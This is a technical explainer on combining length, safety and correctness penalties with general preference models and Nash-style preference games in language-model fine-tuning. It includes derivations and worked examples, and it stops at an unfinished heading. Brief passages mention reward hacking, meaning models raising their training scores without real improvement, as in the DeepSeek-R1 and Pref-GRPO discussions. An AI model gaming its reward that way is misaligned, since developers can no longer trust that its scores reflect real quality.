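# Combining Penalties and Several Objectives When Training on General Preferences Instead of a Scalar Reward

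## Weighted sums of rewards, and what replaces the reward in a general preference model

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model by comparing its answers. This happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has trained on sample answers from human experts. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The judge prefers a polite reply with an explanation and a new date to a response that advises the student to say they were busy.

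Developers usually want responses that are short, safe, or correct as well as ones that judges like. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it easy to include these other objectives because it turns the judges' choices into a score for each response, and developers can add other scores to it. Some newer methods don't produce that score, so it is much less obvious where a length penalty should go.

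The number comes from a reward model, which takes one prompt and one response y and outputs a scalar reward r(y). This reward doesn't depend on any other response. We omit the prompt from the notation because it stays fixed in what follows. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, the reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single score instead of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

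Judges supply choices and not scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring y to y' depend only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. Otherwise, the option with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Zeng and colleagues derive this rule by modeling a judge who perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly this rule. Training then fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged.

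### Adding terms to a reward

Suppose a reward model gives each response a helpfulness score h(y). A program checks the final answer and returns v(y) = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which makes v a verifiable reward. Length costs λ per hundred tokens. The total is

h(y) + 2·v(y) − λ·(tokens in y)/100.

At λ = 0.5, a correct 600-token answer with a helpfulness of 3.0 totals 3.0 + 2 − 3.0 = 2.0. A correct 200-token answer with a helpfulness of 2.2 totals 3.2, so it ranks higher. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 4.4 and 4.0, and the long answer ranks higher. The order flips at λ = 0.2. Each total is a weighted sum r(y) − λc(y), where r(y) is everything except the penalty and c(y) is the cost.

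A weighted sum works because each response has its own total, regardless of which response it is compared with. The weights also fix how much of one objective offsets another, and this tradeoff is the same for every response. At λ = 0.5, a correct answer offsets 400 extra tokens, and a point of helpfulness offsets 200. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that point multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by e, or about 2.7.

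Sums of this kind are common in practice. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers added together a rule-based reward for reasoning, a reward-model score, a format reward and a reward based on the language of the output. They used the preference-based part only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on it risked reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, treats safety as another term in the sum. The researchers wrote rules for ranking responses, fitted a scoring function to the resulting rankings, and added its output to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. When the model should refuse a request, for example, the rules rank a short apology with a statement of inability highest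 and deduct a point for judgemental language. The speech system in *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) puts explicit weights on accuracy, linguistic quality and a format term that contains a quadratic length penalty.

Some recipes use something other than a plain sum. For a corporate assistant, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports trials of explicit length penalties and several other corrections to a verifiable reward. The developers settled on a correction that penalises a response if its reward-model score is below the average score of eight answers to the same prompt from a stronger model. This correction still needs scalar scores, just as the sum does.

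A length term can substantially change both a model's output length and its benchmark score. *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for staying near the reference length, which averaged 97 tokens. Without the reward, the model averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark. With it, the model averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6. The researchers attribute the higher score to verbosity and kept the length term. They call the runs without it preliminary, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a smaller model's results changed in the same direction.

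### Why the weight works as a dial

The sum has a further property that is easy to take for granted: turning λ up lowers the cost, smoothly and at a known rate. To see why, treat the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses. RLHF does not simply maximise the total reward. It also charges the policy for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The charge is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and is zero when the two policies coincide. The objective is therefore

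E[r(y) − λc(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. As Zeng and colleagues set out, a problem of this form has an exact solution:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z(λ),

with Z(λ) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Now take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to λ. The exponent contributes −c(y)/β, and the normalising constant contributes E[c]/β, so

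d log π_λ(y)/dλ = −(c(y) − E[c])/β.

Responses that cost more than average lose probability and cheaper ones gain it. Multiplying by c(y)·π_λ(y) and summing over all responses gives the effect on the mean cost:

dE[c]/dλ = −Var(c)/β.

A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the mean cost. The mean cost falls faster when the policy's responses still differ more in cost, and more slowly when a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. By the same steps, the mean reward changes at the rate −Cov(r, c)/β, so it falls to the extent that higher-cost responses also tend to have higher rewards.

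For example, suppose three responses of 600, 400 and 200 tokens are equally likely under π_ref and have equal reward, with β = 1 and the cost measured in hundreds of tokens. At λ = 0, the mean length is 400 tokens and the variance of the cost is 8/3. The formula predicts that λ = 0.1 will cut the mean by about 27 tokens, and the exact mean is 373.5. At λ = 1, the mean is 230 tokens and the variance is 0.63. Raising λ further therefore shortens responses more slowly, because few long ones remain. These figures are for the exact optimum, which real training only approaches.

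### Preferences with no reward behind them

A general preference model takes two responses and outputs P(y ≻ y'), the probability that the first is preferred. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. The probabilities need not come from differences of rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from a language model prompted to say which of two answers it prefers, then training it further on human choices.

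One reason to replace the reward with a general preference model is accuracy. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of the best reward models of the time at 70–80%, and cite a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that did about as well as a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The deeper reason is that preferences may be intransitive, so that people prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

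From here on, the example is a circle of three responses. A has 600 tokens, B has 400 and C has 200. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The table gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (600 tokens) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B (400 tokens) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C (200 tokens) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

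There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning no single response that beats each of the others more often than not.

Whether individual people have circular preferences is an old dispute in psychology, and nothing here depends on it. A circle can come from pooling people who are each perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three raters, who in the present labels rank the responses C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The pooled preference is a cycle with probability 2/3 on every link, close to the example's 0.7. (A single judge who combines several criteria can produce cycles as well.)

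No scalar reward fits such data, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once, which is impossible. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a similar cycle. A developer could still fit a Bradley–Terry reward, but Munos and colleagues prove that when the model cannot match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were in the training data.

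In the example, if the three responses appear equally often in the comparisons, each wins half the time overall and the fit gives all three the same reward. If A instead makes up half the data and the others a quarter each, C gets the highest reward because it is often compared with A and usually beats it. The fitted reward puts C about 0.2 above A and A about 0.2 above B, so C is about 0.4 above B even though B beats C 70% of the time. We can still subtract λc(y) from these rewards, but the exchange rate between tokens and quality would depend on how often each response happened to be sampled, and it would change with the next batch of data.

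### The preference game

If no response has a worth of its own, training needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues, like several groups before them, take it from game theory. In the preference game two players each submit a policy. A response comes from each policy, and the first player's payoff is the probability that the first response is preferred, averaged over both draws. Write this as P(π ≻ π'). The second player receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The policy to look for is the one with the best worst case:

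π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

π* is called the von Neumann winner. The game is symmetric between the two players, so no other policy beats π* more than half the time. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) traces it to the "maximal lotteries" of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a von Neumann winner always exists, because a policy may mix responses at random. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as non-domination, meaning that no rival should systematically beat the trained policy, which need not maximise a hidden utility.

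In the cycle, suppose the policy plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always plays A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.3c, which equals 0.5 + 0.2(b − c). An opponent who always plays B wins with probability 0.5 + 0.2(c − a), and one who always plays C wins with probability 0.5 + 0.2(a − b). At equilibrium no opponent can win more than half the time, so b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, and all three probabilities must be equal. Without a penalty, the equilibrium therefore plays each response a third of the time, with an average length of 400 tokens.

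If some preferences in a cycle are stronger than others, the mixture is uneven. Swamy and colleagues show that in a general three-way cycle, each response gets a probability proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. They also trained small policies on such cycles. With their game-based method, the average policy over training approached the right mixture, while the reward-model method always ended up choosing a single response.

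Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also serves a divided population better. In another of their examples, the preferences of three nearly equal groups of raters form a cycle. When one group is slightly smaller than the others, reward training puts all its probability on one response, and when that group becomes slightly larger, it switches entirely to another. The equilibrium gives each response a probability near one third in both cases and shifts only slightly between them. The formal result guarantees only a win rate against rival policies, so it doesn't establish whether a user who sends a single prompt is well served by a randomly drawn response.

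Practical training keeps the KL penalty. Nash learning from human feedback, the set-up of Munos and colleagues, charges both players for drifting from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, π_ref) + τ·KL(π', π_ref).

Here τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β did before. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. At each training step, their method draws one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, gets the preference model's probability that the first wins, and adjusts the policy to raise that probability minus the KL penalty. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that an idealised version, which stores a separate probability for every response, converges to the equilibrium; the version for language models approximates it. In a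 text summarisation trial judged by a large language model, mixtures with a modest share of the reference policy did best.

The equilibrium satisfies an equation that looks much like the earlier one:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

In a general preference model, r(y) is replaced by P(y ≻ π*), the probability that y beats a response drawn from the policy itself. This probability changes with the policy. Against a policy that plays A, B and C equally often, each response scores 0.5. Against a policy that plays C half the time and A and B a quarter each, B scores 0.55 and A scores 0.45. The derivation of λ as a dial held r(y) fixed while λ changed, which can't be done with P(y ≻ π*). Terms that give each response its own number, such as a token count, can still enter the game's payoff.

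If a true reward exists and there is no KL penalty or other restriction on the policy, the game reduces to ordinary reward training, because the von Neumann winner is then the reward-maximising policy, as Swamy and colleagues note. Under a restriction, the game and reward training can favour different policies. Munos and colleagues take three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and allow only policies that play the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The highest mean reward, 0.73, comes from playing only the first two responses. But always playing the third, which has a mean reward of 0.69, beats that mixture with probability 50/99. A KL penalty is a softer restriction and can produce the same disagreement. Ye and colleagues avoid it by changing the payoff from the probability P to its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds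 equal r(y) − r(y'), so the game separates into two ordinary reward problems, one for each player.

In the three-response cycle, regularising the game does not change the equilibrium as long as the reference policy also gives A, B and C equal probability. Every response then scores 0.5 against the equilibrium, so the exponential factor is the same for all three and the mean length stays at 400 tokens for any τ.

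## Adding a penalty to the payoff of the preference game

Models trained on the preference game can become very wordy. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested Direct Nash Optimization, an algorithm that approximates the von Neumann winner. In each round, the model writes five answers to a prompt, a stronger model rates them alongside an answer of its own, and the first model trains on pairs of answers whose ratings are far apart. After three rounds, the average answer had grown from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The rating instructions included conciseness as one of the qualities to rate, but nothing else in the rating step controlled length. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so the exact increases are uncertain, but the algorithm's original developers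 also reported that lengths at least doubled.

Some of this growth in length may be unrelated to judges' preferences. Tsai and colleagues note that this kind of training loss can separate good answers from bad ones simply by making outputs longer. A penalty in the payoff acts on the preferences, so it might not remove this effect.

### Charging both players

Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff in the preference game changes neither player's best choice. It makes a tie worth zero and turns each player's gain into the other's loss. We can then subtract the cost of the first player's response and add the cost of the second player's:

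u_λ(y, y') = P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − λ(c(y) − c(y')).

Swapping y and y' flips the sign of the whole expression, a property called antisymmetry. Both players therefore still face the same game. It still has an equilibrium policy that no rival beats on average, and a single model can play both sides during training. Munos and colleagues had already treated the KL penalty this way, subtracting it for one player and adding it for the other.

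The first player's payoff includes a bonus that grows with the length of the opponent's answer, y'. The first player has no influence over y', so the bonus doesn't change its best choice, but it keeps the payoffs summing to zero while penalizing both players for length. If the first player were penalized for its own tokens and the second player received the negative of that payoff, the second player would have no reason to be brief, and the two would need different policies.

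The term fits easily into existing algorithms. In the method of Munos and colleagues, each update moves the policy towards or away from a sampled response y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

With the penalty, this quantity also includes −λ(c(y) − c(y')). The c(y') term adds noise to individual updates but doesn't change their average direction, because the opponent's response is drawn independently of y.

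Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use a different kind of update. The model writes pairs of responses and a judge picks a winner and a loser from each. The loss then pushes the winner's log-probability above the loser's, measured relative to a blend of the reference policy and the previous round's policy. The target for this margin is 1/(2η), where a larger η means smaller steps. A length penalty would change the target to

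(1/2 − λ(c(winner) − c(loser)))/η.

At λ = 0.05 per hundred tokens, the target for a winner that is 400 tokens longer than the loser is 0.3/η instead of 0.5/η. If the winner is more than 1,000 tokens longer, the target is negative and training favours the loser. The paper doesn't include this penalty, but its proof still holds with it, because the penalty is a difference between two terms that each depend on only one response.

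That proof assumes pairs drawn directly from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues instead generated eight responses per prompt in their experiments, ran a tournament of eleven comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. With pairs chosen this way, the modified target would be only approximately right. The tournament would also need to account for length, or it could discard the short response that the penalty is supposed to favour.

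### A penalty that leaves the average length unchanged

Below, we describe how the penalty affects the equilibrium. These results, including those for the KL-regularised game, are our own calculations from the definition of the game, not published findings.

Take the cycle from before, in which A has 600 tokens, B has 400 and C has 200, and each link has a probability of 0.7. With λ measured per hundred tokens, the payoff of A against B falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 2λ. The payoff of B against C falls by the same amount, while that of C against A rises to 0.2 + 4λ. As long as λ is below 0.1, all three are positive and the cycle survives. Each response's share is proportional to the payoff between the other two, so the shares of A, B and C are

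(0.2 − 2λ, 0.2 + 4λ, 0.2 − 2λ)/0.6.

A and C always have equal shares. One is 200 tokens longer than B and the other is 200 tokens shorter, so the mean length is exactly 400 tokens throughout this range.

| λ per 100 tokens | A (600 tokens) | B (400 tokens) | C (200 tokens) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 400 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 400 |
| 0.09 | 3% | 93% | 3% | 400 |
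| above 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 200 |

By λ = 0.09, the penalty has almost eliminated the 600-token answers, but it has almost eliminated the 200-token ones too. At λ = 0.05, C scores 0.1 against an equal mixture of the three, so the policy at first gains by playing C more. But B still beats C after the penalty, so playing B becomes more rewarding as C becomes more common. At equilibrium, the policy plays B two thirds of the time.

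At λ = 0.1, B ties with both A and C, and any mixture of B and C is an equilibrium, so the mean length could be anything from 200 to 400 tokens. Above 0.1, C beats both A and B, and the policy always plays C. A developer who wanted an average of 300 tokens couldn't get it by choosing λ, which is one reason to limit length directly.

Jumps also happen with ordinary rewards. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum puts all its probability on the response with the highest total and switches abruptly when another response overtakes it. If A, B and C had equal rewards, even a tiny λ would move the mean length straight to 200 tokens. The cycle adds a range of λ in which the policy keeps changing but its mean length doesn't.

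### Why the average cost moves in steps

The evenly spaced lengths make the arithmetic neat, but the result doesn't depend on them. Let p be an equilibrium at λ₁ and q an equilibrium at a higher value, λ₂. Write c(p) for the mean cost of p and u_λ(p, q) for its average payoff against q. Only the penalty differs between the two games, so

u_λ₂(p, q) = u_λ₁(p, q) − (λ₂ − λ₁)(c(p) − c(q)).

No policy beats p at λ₁ or q at λ₂, so u_λ₁(p, q) ≥ 0 and u_λ₂(p, q) ≤ 0. Both can hold only if c(p) ≥ c(q). Raising λ therefore never raises the mean cost, whatever the preferences are. The same proof works with KL regularisation, because the KL terms are identical in both games and cancel.

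Suppose that p and q give positive probability to the same set of responses. No response can score more than zero against an equilibrium, and the equilibrium's own responses score zero on average, because antisymmetry makes its payoff against itself zero. Each of those responses must therefore score exactly zero. So q scores zero against p at λ₁, and p scores zero against q at λ₂. Both payoffs in the equation are then zero, which leaves c(p) = c(q). In particular, if the equilibria with and without the penalty both give positive probability to every response, their mean costs are equal.

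A finite set of responses has only finitely many subsets, so the mean cost of an unregularised game falls in steps as λ rises. It stays constant while the policy keeps using the same responses, and drops when the policy replaces some of them with lower-cost ones. The mean can take values between two levels only at the λ where it drops from one to the other.

Each prompt has its own game with its own steps, so a plot of average length over thousands of prompts would probably be smoother. But the height and position of each step depend on how strong the preferences are for that prompt, which a developer can't tell from λ alone.

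### Restoring the KL penalty

With KL regularisation, the cost joins the win probability in the exponent of the equilibrium formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((P(y ≻ π) − λc(y))/τ).

The steps do become smooth, but P(y ≻ π) shifts along with the policy and works against the penalty.

To measure this, take a uniform reference policy and a cycle in which every link has the margin a = P − 1/2. In the example, a = 0.2. For a small λ, let dA, dB and dC be the changes in the three shares from one third. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula and keeping only first-order terms gives

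3τ·dA = a(dB − dC) − 2λ

3τ·dB = a(dC − dA)

3τ·dC = a(dA − dB) + 2λ.

Because the changes add up to zero, subtracting the last line from the first gives 3τ(dA − dC) = 3a·dB − 4λ. The middle line gives dB = −a(dA − dC)/(3τ). Combining them,

dA − dC = −(4λ/(3τ)) · 1/(1 + a²/(3τ²)).

The mean cost changes by 2(dA − dC), in hundreds of tokens. If all three responses were tied instead of forming a cycle, a would be zero, the last factor would be one, and the mean would fall at the rate Var(c)/τ, the same rate as in reward training with τ in place of β. The cycle multiplies this rate by 1/(1 + a²/(3τ²)). At a = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, this factor is about 0.16, so length responds to a small penalty less than a sixth as strongly as it would without the cycle.

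The loss comes from how the shares interact. A beats B and B beats C, so when the penalty makes A rarer, B becomes more common, which helps A and hurts C. Both effects push the mean length back up.

For larger values of λ, we can solve the equilibrium equation numerically. The table shows mean lengths in tokens, with τ = 0.05 wherever there is a KL penalty.

| λ per 100 tokens | Cycle, no KL penalty | Cycle, with KL penalty | Three tied responses, with KL penalty |
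|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 392 | 348 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 362 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 300 | 204 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 224 | 200 |

With tied responses, most of the shortening happens at small values of λ. In the cycle, small values have little effect and length falls fastest near the threshold of 0.1, so a developer who extrapolated from a few small values would underestimate the effect of the next increase.

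In reward training, weakening the KL penalty by lowering β makes the initial response to λ stronger. In the cycle, lowering τ does this only down to τ = a/√3, or about 0.115 in the example, where the initial rate, Var(c)·τ/(τ² + a²/3), is highest. Below that, a smaller τ makes length less sensitive to λ. Raising λ from zero to 0.01 removes about 8 tokens from the mean length at τ = 0.05, but only about 2 at τ = 0.01.

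Other preferences produce other factors, but none can make the dial faster than Var(c)/τ. Let g(y) be the rate at which log π(y) changes with λ. We differentiate the logarithm of the equilibrium formula, multiply by π(y)g(y) and sum over all responses. The preference terms then cancel in pairs, because the margin of y over y' is the negative of the margin of y' over y. What remains is

τ·Var(g) = −Cov(g, c) = −dE[c]/dλ.

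A squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so the mean cost falls at a rate between zero and Var(c)/τ. The rate equals Var(c)/τ exactly when each margin is a difference between two single-response scores, as it is when all responses are tied.

### What λ measures

In the game, λ measures the penalty in win probability. At λ = 0.05 per hundred tokens, a response that is 100 tokens longer than its opponent exactly offsets its penalty if judges prefer it 55% of the time, and one that is 400 tokens longer does so at 70%. In a weighted sum, λ measures the penalty in reward points instead. The Bradley–Terry model lets us convert between the two units, but not at a single rate.

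Near a tie, a small difference in reward changes the win probability by about a quarter as much, so a penalty of 0.5 reward points per hundred tokens is close to λ = 0.125 in the game. This conversion does not hold for lopsided comparisons. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 54% takes 0.16 reward points, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes 1.65. In the game, both improvements add 4 percentage points to the payoff, so at λ = 0.05 each offsets the penalty on 80 extra tokens.

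Win probability is also bounded, so no response can have a margin above 0.5. At λ = 0.05, a response that is more than 1,000 tokens longer than its rival therefore always loses the penalised comparison. For example, a guess that is 1,100 tokens shorter than a full proof beats it even when every judge prefers the proof. If the penalty is instead subtracted from a scalar reward, a large enough reward can outweigh any length.

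The ceiling can create a cycle out of consistent preferences. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and lengths of 200, 500 and 800 tokens. Judges prefer the 500-token response to the 200-token one 88% of the time, the 800-token response to the 500-token one 88% of the time, and the 800-token response to the 200-token one 98% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for a difference of 300 tokens is 0.3, which is less than the margin of 0.38. The penalty for a difference of 600 tokens is 0.6, which is more than the margin of 0.48. After the penalty, the 500-token response beats the 200-token one, the 800-token response beats the 500-token one, and the 200-token response beats the 800-token one.

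A weighted sum can't do this, because totals always have an order. So adding a penalty to win probabilities can bring in the slow response to λ described above even where a scalar reward would have explained the judges' choices completely. (Adding the penalty to the log-odds avoids the problem in this example.)

### Results on transformed payoffs

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, change the payoff in another way, replacing P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ is any function of the probability. They ask which choices of Ψ preserve the good properties of the original game, assuming that no two different responses tie.

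Their first requirement is that when a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium always plays it. They prove that this holds exactly when Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t under 1/2, and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above it. The function doesn't even have to be increasing. A stronger requirement concerns the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. For the equilibrium to stay inside this set, and provided Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Ψ must also satisfy

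Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

After subtracting the constant Ψ(1/2), this is antisymmetry again. Both the plain probability and the log-odds pass the test.

These theorems don't cover an added penalty. In the cycle, A beats B and C beats A with the same probability, 0.7, so every Ψ gives those two comparisons the same payoff. With a length penalty at λ = 0.05, their payoffs are 0.1 and 0.4, which no function of the probability alone can produce. The original guarantees shouldn't hold either, because a penalty is meant to let a short response beat a popular long one.

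The part of Shi and colleagues' proof showing that the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set also works for u_λ, as long as "beats" means having a positive payoff after the penalty. That part uses only the antisymmetry of the payoff and the sign of each comparison.

Adding a penalty to the payoff is useful for enforcing a safety rule. Let c(y) be 1 if a response breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and set λ to 0.6. Even if every judge prefers the response that breaks the rule, its payoff against a compliant one is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Every compliant response then beats every violating one, so an equilibrium without a KL penalty never uses a violation when a compliant response is available. Any λ above 0.5 has this effect. In a weighted sum of rewards, the weight needed depends on how high the rewards can go, which a developer may not know. With a KL penalty, violations keep some probability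 under both methods, and neither method helps if the program that checks the rule makes mistakes.

A penalty makes the equilibrium somewhat less robust to errors in the preference model. Shi and colleagues point out that a learned preference model only approximates human preferences, and that the Condorcet winner stays the same as long as the model puts each comparison on the correct side of one half. Once we subtract a penalty, the size of each margin matters too. Suppose a preference model is underconfident and gives 0.6 for every link of the cycle instead of 0.7. The equilibrium without a penalty is still an equal mixture, but with a penalty the jump to 200 tokens comes at λ = 0.05 instead of 0.1. A value of λ tuned for one preference model may therefore have quite a different effect with another, even if both models pick the same winner in every comparison.

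Shi and colleagues report that several preference models in practical use don't guarantee that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one, and warn that the equilibrium may then fall outside the Smith set. Averaging the estimates from both orders of presentation restores the antisymmetry.

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy that always gives that response ignores almost half of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy could instead give each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues' last result is that no smooth transformation Ψ of the preferences can make this policy the unique equilibrium in general. The result doesn't apply to payoffs with an added term. If the payoff is the log-odds and the reference policy is uniform, adding a KL penalty with τ = 1 gives exactly this policy, by the formula for ordinary reward training.

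### Experiments with extra terms

A brief search found no published experiment that adds a length or safety penalty to the payoff of a preference game, though one may exist. Researchers do test the KL penalty. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their objective, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, fell from 42.6% to 41.6%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, fell from 37.8% to 36.5%. Both differences are small. "Length-controlled" means that AlpacaEval's scoring corrects for length, while the training objective has no term for it.

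*RSPO* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. It trained models by self-play with several penalties for moving away from the reference policy, including forward KL and the KL penalty used so far, also called reverse KL. Forward KL averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's responses, so it penalizes the trained policy for rarely giving answers that the reference policy often gives.

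A stronger reverse KL penalty made responses longer, while a stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter and also lowered the win rate. The researchers attribute the shortening to forward KL's tendency to spread probability across the reference policy's responses. For Mistral 7B, they used a linear combination of the two penalties to get reverse KL's better win rates and forward KL's shorter responses.

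A developer can therefore put two weighted terms into a preference game and affect response length through one of them. But forward KL doesn't penalize each token directly, because it depends on the whole distribution of responses. The experiment doesn't test whether a direct per-token penalty would produce the slow start and steep middle of the calculated curve.

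## Turning comparisons into win rates that can be added to other rewards

Most reinforcement-learning code for language models requires one number as the reward for each response. Developers who have only a judge's comparisons can sample several responses to a prompt, have the judge compare them with each other, and use the share of comparisons each response wins as its reward. They can then add a length penalty or the score from a correctness check to that reward.

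Most methods of this kind build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt. G is often 8 or 16.
2. The judge compares every pair, which takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or compares each response with a single chosen one, which takes only G − 1.
3. Each response i gets a win rate w_i, the share of its comparisons that it won. If the judge outputs probabilities, w_i is their average.
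4. The developer adds the other terms: R_i = w_i + μv_i − λc_i, where v_i is a verifiable reward with weight μ and c_i is a cost such as length.
5. The algorithm converts each total into a group-relative advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R).
6. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

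Within one group, R_i works like the weighted sum used in ordinary reward training, except that the win rate w_i depends on the other members of the group. In the earlier cycle, A's win rate is 0.7 if the other members are all B and 0.3 if they are all C.

### Tests on images and summaries

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used win rates to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. It generated eight images for each prompt, and a second model judged all 28 pairs. The researchers chose win rates because reward models gave similar images nearly identical scalar scores, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turned meaningless gaps into large advantages. When the researchers trained on scalar scores, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated.

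They also trained a version on win rates computed from the old scores, where one image beats another if its score is higher. This separates the effect of using win rates from that of using a new judge. The table shows results on UniGenBench (their own benchmark) and GenEval, which both test whether images match their prompts. The last column is a separate score for visual appeal.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
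|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| Scalar scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from the scalar scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge, plus a CLIP score | 70.02 | 71.26 | 6.44 |

Converting the scores into win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and the pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the gain came from the judge. But the conversion removed much of the drift towards dark images, which is why the researchers credit the win rates with making training stable.

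Their explanation that win rates are more spread out than scores can't be complete, because step 5 rescales both. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 give the same advantages as win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The conversion does change the relative spacing. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.50 give advantages of −0.73, −0.69 and 1.41, but their win rates are still 0, 0.5 and 1. The conversion therefore reduces the influence of one unusually high score but increases that of a meaningless gap of 0.01.

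The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. Both prompt-matching benchmarks improved by less than a point, while all four of the study's image-quality measures fell slightly. Wang and colleagues report no obvious reward hacking in this run, but they report only one setting, so we can't tell how the tradeoff changes with the weight on the CLIP score.

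Pairwise judging takes longer, but not prohibitively so. It raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16. The method also tolerated mistakes by the judge. Randomly reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar conversion on text. It ranks the responses in a group by reward-model score, gives the best an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. This is the same as computing win rates from the scores and setting the advantage to 4(w_i − 1/2). In a summarisation task with an 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, well before the end of training. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, because with eight responses per group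 the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO.

### Comparing with one random response

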